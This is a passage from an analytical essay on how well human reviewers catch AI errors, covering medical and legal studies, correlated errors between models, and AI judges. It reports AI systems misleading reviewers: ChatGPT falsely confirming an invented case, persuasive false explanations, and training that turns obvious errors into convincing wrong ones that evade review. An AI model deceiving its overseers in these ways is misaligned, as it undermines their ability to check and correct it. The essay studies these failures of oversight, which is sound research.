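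Part of this excess arises from pooling easy and hard tasks. Calculating the expected number separately for each task gives a lower ratio:

| Task | Questions | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts (FACTS Search) | 180 | 13 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Reading long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 19 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 73 | 62.5 | 1.2 |
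| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 88 | 19 | 15.6 | 1.2 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 88 | 66 | 62.1 | 1.1 |
| Spotting manipulation (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spotting false claims (Web of Lies) | 60 | 4 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Spotting sabotage (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 13 | 15.6 | 0.8 |

The expected numbers add up to about 182, so the ratio within tasks is 1.16. Just over half of the excess in the pooled figure comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Measuring error rates separately for each kind of work could remove that part from a safety argument. The remainder comes from differences between questions of the same kind. The three smallest tasks had too few joint failures for their individual ratios to mean much.

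Sabotage is the only task with a ratio below 1, but it offers little support for human review, because people judged only 42% of these transcripts correctly. The AI judged 58% correctly. About two thirds of the transcripts in the full set contained sabotage, so answering "suspicious" every time would have beaten both. On the manipulation task, people and the AI were each right more than 80% of the time, but Xu and colleagues noticed that they caught different things. The cases that only people got right typically involved social tactics, such as steering the conversation to obtain a researcher's email address, while those that only the AI got right involved technical threats, such as a suspicious link. These differences are promising, but people and the AI disagreed on only 13 of the 60 questions, too few to establish that each is generally better at catching one kind of threat.

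The participants did not work entirely separately from AI, because Xu and colleagues let them search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Anyone who consulted a language model may have picked up mistakes that GPT-5-mini also made, which would raise the ratio. Errors in the official answers would also raise it, because a person and the AI who both answered one of those questions correctly would both be marked wrong.

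At least one of the two answers, the human's or the AI's, was right on 77.8% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 77.8%. The best method Xu and colleagues tried chose by confidence and scored 69.3%, barely better than the AI's 68.9%. The AI was often confident when it was wrong, so the method chose the human answer on only nine of the 85 questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

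### What assistance changed

Xu and colleagues also tested two forms of AI assistance on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. In the first, 46 new participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. In the second, the AI divided each question into parts, 59 other participants helped with the parts where its confidence was low, and the AI assembled a final answer. The table shows how often the individual answers were right.

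| | AI right alone (46 questions) | AI wrong alone (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown two AI answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| People helping with parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the AI's answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could be chance. Participants adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when its own answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. In the second case, those who rejected the suggestions did slightly better, with 29% right against 22%. (Some who adopted one were right because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct.)

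The gap between the two columns, which is the coherence index of Strigini and colleagues, was 0.24 without assistance and 0.36 when people saw the AI's answers. So about two thirds of the assisted gap was there before the AI could influence anyone, because the questions the AI got wrong were also harder for people. The gap grew with assistance because people improved more on the questions the AI got right, not because they got worse on the ones it got wrong.

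Dividing the questions helped with finding facts, but all 17 final answers on deception were wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the question into ten parts about weeds, plants and cats. None were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so participants could not correct the omission by answering the parts well.

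### Expert reviewers and better models

The lay participants' ratio of 1.1 on Humanity's Last Exam looks close to what independent errors would give, but they got 77 of the 88 questions wrong, so correlation could hardly make them a much worse check. Correlation matters more for experts, as it did for Zöller and colleagues' groups of five physicians. A ratio measured with lay people therefore can't be applied to experts, even for the same AI.

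Early language models often repeated popular misconceptions. In 2021, TruthfulQA tested several models on 817 questions that invite such errors, and the best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Since people avoided most of these errors, a reviewer could have caught many of them. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models did better on questions that people found easy, a pattern they called difficulty concordance. But even the largest models got some easy questions wrong, and people checking answers to hard questions often missed errors.

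Newer models avoid many mistakes that people make. On 180 short factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out of their main analysis, GPT-5-mini was right on 98% and the human majority on 82%. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios, GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 71% for people. Those two models' answers were also less similar to people's than some weaker models' answers were. This lower similarity does not make people better at checking the models, because a model's answers become less like people's whenever it correctly answers a question that people get wrong. A reviewer's value depends on the questions that the model still gets wrong.

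On those questions, the medical evidence suggests more overlap. In Zöller and colleagues' data, a physician missed 62% of the weakest model's errors and 70% of the strongest model's. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 150 invented primary-care consultations. All five named the wrong main diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was also wrong. Physicians were wrong in 43% of cases overall, so if their errors were independent of the models', we would expect this in at most three or four of the eight.

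Eight cases is a small sample, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes one of the systems. Some of the eight reference diagnoses may also have been debatable, in which case good physicians and good models would both disagree with them. But the pattern fits Knight and Leveson's explanation for shared faults in software, which is that testing removes idiosyncratic mistakes and leaves the shared ones. If better training does the same for AI, a reviewer's miss rate measured on one model's errors will underestimate the rate for its more accurate successor.

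## What changes once the reviewer has seen the AI's answer?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people and AI systems that answered separately. But a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming a judgment, so the reviewer's chance of making a mistake can depend on whether the AI made one.

Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms with software that assigns each one a category of suspicion. Reading alone, the radiologist would put a certain image in category 4, which calls for a biopsy. The software puts it in category 3, which usually means another scan in a few months. A radiologist who starts from 3 and looks for reasons to change it may well stay there, because people tend to adjust too little from a starting value, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The radiologist may also stop searching after finding a shadow that seems to explain the 3, and leave a second shadow elsewhere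 unexamined.

If mammography software marks nothing, the radiologist may look less carefully and overlook a tumour, which is an error of omission. If it marks harmless tissue, the radiologist may call a healthy patient back for more tests, which is an error of commission. Both are forms of automation bias, and in both the software's mistake causes the reviewer's. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Their eyes also rested on the images less often and more briefly.

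### When deference makes sense

Following an AI can be sensible rather than biased, even when it means the reviewer catches none of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer working alone would get 300 wrong, including 40 of the AI's 100. They would disagree on 320 questions, and the AI would be right on 260 of those. If the reviewer can't tell which disagreements the AI has got wrong, and all mistakes are equally serious, the best policy is to adopt the AI's answer every time. The reviewer's accuracy then rises from 70% to 90%, but the share of the AI's errors that they miss rises from 40% to 100%.

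Deferring to the AI makes even more sense when the AI is more accurate. If the AI made only ten errors and the reviewer alone would have caught six of them, the AI would be right in 98% of their disagreements.

Researchers can measure how much protection the AI's influence removes by taking the cases the AI got wrong and comparing reviewers' miss rates with and without its answer. The cases are equally hard both times, so shared difficulty can't explain a gap. Strigini and colleagues' coherence index can be high either because the software misleads readers or because it merely fails on the images they find hard, and this comparison can distinguish the two.

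As the example shows, even a sensible reviewer can do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. To distinguish bias from reasonable deference, we need to compare how reviewers do with and without the AI across all the cases that look alike to them, such as every X-ray for which the software displays a probability of 40%. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will do worse with the software on some of these cases, but can't do worse on average, because they could always have ignored it.

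### Radiologists with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The X-rays came from 324 patients, and the AI was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 other chest X-rays. For each abnormality, the classifier gave a probability that the patient had it. The radiologists gave their own probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray, and in some conditions they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI never had access to the clinical history.

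One group of 159 radiologists read each patient's X-ray once, under one of the four conditions. A second group of 33 read every X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. A third group of 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

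The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to them but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. A formula that combined the AI's probability with the one a radiologist gave without AI help would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

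The average combines gains and losses. Seeing the AI's probability helped when it was below 20% or when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range or when the radiologist, reading alone, had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition. The radiologists could see that the AI was uncertain in the middle range, so they would have avoided the harm there if they had weighed its probability correctly. Lack of effort is probably not the explanation, because paying some of the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

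### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the readings and found two faults. The first was that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. A perfect reasoner would give each source a weight of 1, but they gave their own judgment 0.88 and the AI 0.26. The second was correlation neglect, as the radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own as if the two were independent, though both came largely from the same X-ray.

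Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what correlation neglect can do. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it, so the odds become 4 to 10. The AI then flags the X-ray, and its flags are also four times as common in patients with the disease. If the two signals are independent once it is known whether the patient has the disease, the odds multiply again:

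1/10 × 4 × 4 = 16/10, a probability of 62%.

But if the AI was only reacting to the same shadow, its flag adds nothing:

1/10 × 4 = 4/10, a probability of 29%.

In the second situation, a radiologist who multiplies by four twice is about twice as confident as the evidence justifies. If the shadow is harmless, both the AI and the radiologist have made the same mistake, and the radiologist takes the AI's agreement as confirmation.

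Correlation neglect can even move a judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose that 9% of patients have the disease and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. On its own, that is a reason to suspect the disease more. But a radiologist who has already seen a large shadow might expect the AI to give 80% if the shadow were really the disease, so an answer of 30% is a reason to suspect it less. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their probabilities when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, although a perfect reasoner would on average have lowered them.

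Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how correlation neglect would affect them. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which they counted as 0 or 1. The average error across the experiment was 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
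| Right direction, no overreaction | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, possible overreaction | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

These changes almost exactly cancel when weighted by their shares, which fits the lack of an average benefit. Underweighting the advice would not produce this pattern on its own, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains from the advice.

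The conclusion that the radiologists showed correlation neglect depends on the model's assumption that their reported probabilities capture everything relevant that they and the AI both took from the X-ray. The finding that uncertain AI predictions made radiologists less accurate does not depend on the model. Results also varied among radiologists, and 48% of them did better on average with the AI.

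### One decision-maker per case

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, it may be better not to show them the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability, mainly for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. The AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. At a high enough cost, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. The assignment with the smallest diagnostic loss would also save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a human reading costs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI."

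This conclusion concerns the best overall results, not protection by several layers. When either the AI or a radiologist decides a case alone, the other can't catch a mistake, so the division of labour avoids correlated errors by giving up the second check. That may be worthwhile in routine diagnosis, where many small improvements add up, but not where a single undetected error could be disastrous. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would improve the way radiologists use AI, and whether their result extends to generative AI.

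### Advice that experimenters made wrong

Other researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice and counted how often people followed them. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with an AI's recommended category, and with the category plus a heatmap of the areas the AI had focused on. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, a change that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes as plausible but not obviously wrong.

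When the shifted recommendation came before the radiologist's own judgment, the radiologist followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came afterwards, the radiologist changed a correct judgment to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). So forming an opinion first gave little protection when the radiologist could still revise it. The 33.9% is also better evidence of influence, because radiologists who saw the recommendation first might have chosen the wrong category anyway, while those who switched had judged correctly before seeing it. The 180 readings include any that were wrong from the start, so radiologists abandoned at least 33.9% of their correct judgments.

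With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. This drop may overstate the value of heatmaps, because the session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists knew the AI better. The heatmaps also presumably reflected the AI's original analysis, so they could look inconsistent with a category that the researchers had altered. When an AI makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis as the category.

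Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the shifted recommendations they saw first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier simulation with 27 radiologists, in which experience also reduced the effect without removing it. In Pesapane and colleagues' study, half of the mammograms showed cancer and the AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be, so the study's rates do not estimate how often radiologists follow wrong advice in ordinary screening.

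*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), an essay on results published in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They did so with or without an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, and scored well if they were more concerned about the emergencies. When the AI's estimates were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants were more concerned about the non-emergencies, since they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

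The AI struggled with cases that the nurses found easy on their own. If the nurses had judged those cases separately, they would have been a good second check, perhaps even better than one whose errors were unrelated to the AI's. Seeing the AI's estimate removed that advantage. Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably recognize when the estimate was wrong. The researchers don't attribute the result to laziness or a decision to leave the work to the AI. Highlighting the relevant data alongside the estimate made no significant difference.

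AI training doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the physicians who received errors were right on about 62% of the other three.

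The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't establish how many of those cases the physicians would have got right on their own. Some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, included a no-AI baseline and reports that incorrect AI advice made them significantly less accurate than no advice.

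### Underuse and correlated errors together

People also often ignore good advice from AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

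But people can follow an AI too rarely when it is right and still too often when it is wrong. If the reviewer who would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong alone switches to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, they correct 78 of their own errors and adopt 18 of the AI's. Their accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, far below the AI's 90%, so they are underusing it. Yet the share of the AI's errors they miss also rises, from 40% to 58%.

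A radiologist can also make both errors in a single judgment. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a radiologist in the shadow-and-flag example would arrive at a probability of about 39%. That is too low if the signals are independent, because the radiologist underweights the AI, and too high if they are redundant, because the flag should not have counted at all.

Seeing an AI's answer doesn't always make people worse at catching its errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, people who saw two AI answers did no worse on the questions that the AI got wrong when working alone. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, found that a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is good evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot,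 but weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes, because following it in a few cases where it was wrong might not noticeably change the notes as a whole.

Reviewers might learn from the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this by showing 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

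Someone who expected the same failure rates to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may have expected less success than they had seen. Even so, their bids fell by only 6 cents while the AI's value fell by 20. The drop in bids differed by only about one cent between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complex ones, and that difference could be chance.

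These failures were visible, and Anthis and colleagues measured willingness to use the AI rather than the ability to catch its mistakes. A reviewer who misses an error normally sees no sign that the AI failed. Unless someone discovers the error later, the reviewer will count it as another time the AI was right.

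## What if the AI also supplies the evidence?

The radiologists in these experiments always had the X-ray, so they could still notice a tumour that the AI had missed. People who work with language models often have no equivalent of the X-ray, because the AI selects the evidence as well as proposing the answer. A doctor may read an AI's summary of a patient's record instead of the record itself, and a lawyer may read the cases that a chatbot found without learning about any others.

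### One summary, two patients

Information reaches such a reviewer through a chain that runs from the world, through the AI's selection, to the reviewer. If two different situations lead to the same selection, the reviewer can't tell them apart. Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. Let W be the full record, S the AI's summary and R the reviewer's decision. If R depends on W only through S, then

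I(W; R) ≤ I(W; S),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A more skilled reviewer makes better use of the summary but can't recover what it leaves out.

Suppose an AI summarizes the records of 1,000 patients with infections and recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for all of them. Twenty are allergic to penicillin, but the AI overlooked the old letters that record their allergies. A pharmacist checks each recommendation against the summary. In an earlier test, she missed only 5% of planted errors in which the summary listed an allergy and the recommendation ignored it. But these 20 summaries look just like the other 980. If she queries 5% of the recommendations at random, she will stop, on average, one dangerous prescription and 49 harmless ones. She will therefore miss 95% of the AI's errors, compared with 5% in the test. The same oversight caused both the wrong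 recommendation and the gap in the summary, so she can't detect the error by comparing them.

A clinician who sees only an AI's summary of a patient's record can still check it for inconsistencies and obvious gaps. If it lists a past reaction to an antibiotic, she may ask which one. She may also query a summary that has no line about allergies. These checks won't work if the AI wrote "no known allergies", or if the missing fact isn't the kind that belongs on a standard list. Reading the full record would solve the problem, but it would use up the time the summary saves. Pilots face a similar limit when several instruments depend on one faulty sensor.

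A false statement can also be consistent. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary said that a patient's diabetes medication was increased because their diabetes control had worsened. This was plausible, but a rater who checked the full record found that the dose was increased because the patient tolerated 500 mg of metformin. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worsening control.

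### How often summaries leave things out

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave written feedback on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. According to *OmitEHR* (2026), they reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations (statements the record does not support). *OmitEHR* also cites *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which studied 100 emergency visits and found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42% contained a hallucination, though the average error had little potential for harm. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a Stanford pilot in which feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations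 in 2%.

These counts include only the omissions that someone noticed, so researchers have to plant omissions to find out how many go unnoticed. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, describe an experiment by another team in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and they caught about the same share of the factual errors.

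Reviewers do better in some settings. *For the record* reviews research on AI note-taking in healthcare and reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But someone who checks a dictated note can often compare it with a recording or their own memory, neither of which comes from the AI.

AI summaries may still be better evidence than summaries written by people. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers who did not know who wrote each summary rated AI one-line summaries above physicians' own for accuracy and completeness. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from public collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A doctor who relies on a colleague's notes is therefore also relying on a secondhand account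 that may be flawed. But different colleagues may leave out different things, while a single AI system could leave out the same kind of fact from every record in a hospital.

One remedy is to link each detail in the summary to its source. In the pilot study of *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on such summaries often reviewed charts faster without losing accuracy. Readers can use the links to check the facts in a summary, but facts it omits have no links.

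### Persuasive false explanations

An AI's explanation of its answer is also evidence that the AI supplies. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of false explanations. They had 589 Americans rate 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either alone or with an explanation written by GPT-3, and could revise their ratings.

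Explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's wrong verdicts about news headlines. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72. False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, perhaps partly because many people already judged the headlines correctly and had little to change after an honest explanation.

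Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to mislead. But false explanations were less convincing when their conclusions did not follow from their premises. This is what one would expect if readers can check whether a conclusion follows but may have no way of knowing whether the premises are true. For example, an AI might blame climate change on vaccine production by naming two real manufacturing processes and falsely claiming that they produce significant emissions.

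Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, an old model, and selected its explanations for quality, so the experiment does not show how often an AI would mislead people this much without being prompted to. A model trained to win approval might learn to produce convincing explanations without anyone selecting them.

Explanations can also help reviewers catch errors. Danry and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI. Heatmaps appeared to do the same in Pesapane and colleagues' mammography experiment. A heatmap directs the radiologist to a part of the image that they can examine. An explanation seems more likely to expose a mistake if the reader can compare it with something the AI didn't supply.

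### Asking the chatbot whether its cases are real

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer asked a chatbot to confirm evidence it had supplied. Steven Schwartz represented Roberto Mata in a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, which argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents that would defeat this argument, and ChatGPT invented several. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca reviewed the filing for flow and grammar, then signed it without reading any of the cases. Schwartz searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he didn't tell the court.

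At some point, Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it answered that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases. It is unclear whether he believed this. He first implied that the answer had reassured him, but later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Castel took the shifting accounts as evidence of bad faith and sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

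The answer was useless as a check no matter when Schwartz asked for it, because it came from the source he was supposed to be checking. Avianca's lawyers and the court exposed the fakes by searching for the cases elsewhere. A careful reader might also have become suspicious, because the invented opinion begins with Susan Varghese suing over a death and later describes Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight. A more capable model would probably produce a fake with fewer such inconsistencies.

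Invented cases are easier to catch than omitted ones, which leave no citation to look up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his argument, so he might have received a one-sided list even if every case had been real. Castel found no evidence that LoDuca asked whether Schwartz had come across any contrary precedent.

Courts have since found many more filings of this kind. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material. It contained 212 cases in July 2025, when Jones (2025) shared it on a system safety mailing list. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. According to an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn that Willison quotes, most of the American cases as of October 2025 involved people representing themselves,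 so there was often no lawyer to review the filing. The database doesn't count invented cases that lawyers catch before filing or that nobody ever catches.

Courts continue to fine lawyers over material that AI invented. In September 2026, a New Mexico court fined a lawyer over police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them $3,000. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

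### Asking a second model

A reviewer could instead consult a model from another company. If that model reads only the first model's summary, it is in the same position as the reviewer. If it reads the full record, it may find what the first one left out, unless both models tend to overlook the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

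The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so the share of one model's errors that another repeats is lower. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the second repeats 30% of the first one's errors, and the two are wrong 8% of the time when they agree. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong answers at random, those figures would be about 7% and 2%. A reviewer who treats their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence makes the same mistake as the radiologists who showed correlation neglect.

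Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more accurate. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. They measured similarity with a version of κ that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

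Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Both this study and Kim and colleagues' used models that are now far behind the best, so the amount of overlap may differ today.

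Mixing models still helps. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where they had differed most from the smaller models before this training. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, voting also worked better with several models than with one.

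Kim and colleagues measured the benefit of using different models in a simulated job market where up to 20 employers used AI to rank the same applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. If all the employers used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Some of that 20% may have been weak candidates whom the models were right to reject, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

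Changing the model may do less to catch omissions than changing the task. Fox and colleagues made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, and had AI judges score each note against the transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. These judges used a GPT model, and a Gemini model showed the same weakness. All of them had the full transcript, which included the missing fact.

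The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One such method flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the sound notes, and another flagged 37% and 6%. Both failed when an AI had deleted the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere in the note.

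## Does training on human approval leave the errors people miss?

Most chatbots are trained partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters mark down answers when they notice errors, so training tends to remove those errors and leave the others. A reviewer who resembles the raters then faces mostly the errors that both are worst at catching.

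Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs contain an error, and that half of these errors are obvious and half are subtle. The raters and the reviewer each miss 10% of the obvious errors and 90% of the subtle ones. Training then replaces 90% of the obvious errors with correct answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 5% | 0.5% |
| Subtle errors | 5% | 5% |
| All errors | 10% | 5.5% |
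| Errors that escape | 5% | 4.55% |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 50% | 83% |

The model makes 45% fewer errors, but the number that escape review falls by only 9%. The reviewer's miss rate rises from 50% to 83%, although the reviewer hasn't changed. Multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate in a safety argument would predict that errors escape review in 2.75% of outputs, well below the true 4.55%.

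A reviewer with the opposite strengths, who misses 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, would also have missed half of all errors before the AI was trained, but only 17% afterward.

People can find subtle errors much harder to catch than obvious ones, even when they look for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that made the supplied tests fail, and participants readily identified it. In others, the code passed the tests despite the defect, and participants failed to fix it in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some extra checking, but often not the kind that would reveal the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and rerunning the supplied example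 would not necessarily have exposed this.

### Selection, persuasion and deception

The worked example describes passive selection, in which training removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the rest. This raises the reviewer's miss rate but can't increase the number of errors that get past review.

Learned persuasion can increase escapes, the errors that get past the reviewer. A model that can't find the right answer may learn to give a wrong one that looks right, which turns an obvious error into a subtle one. In the example, escapes would rise above their original 5% if more than one in nine of the obvious errors that training removed became subtle instead of being corrected. If half of them did, escapes would rise to 6.6% even though the error rate fell from 10% to 7.75% and the model's ratings improved.

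Unlike deliberate deception, neither process requires the model to detect that its answer is wrong.

### The experiment on convincing wrong answers

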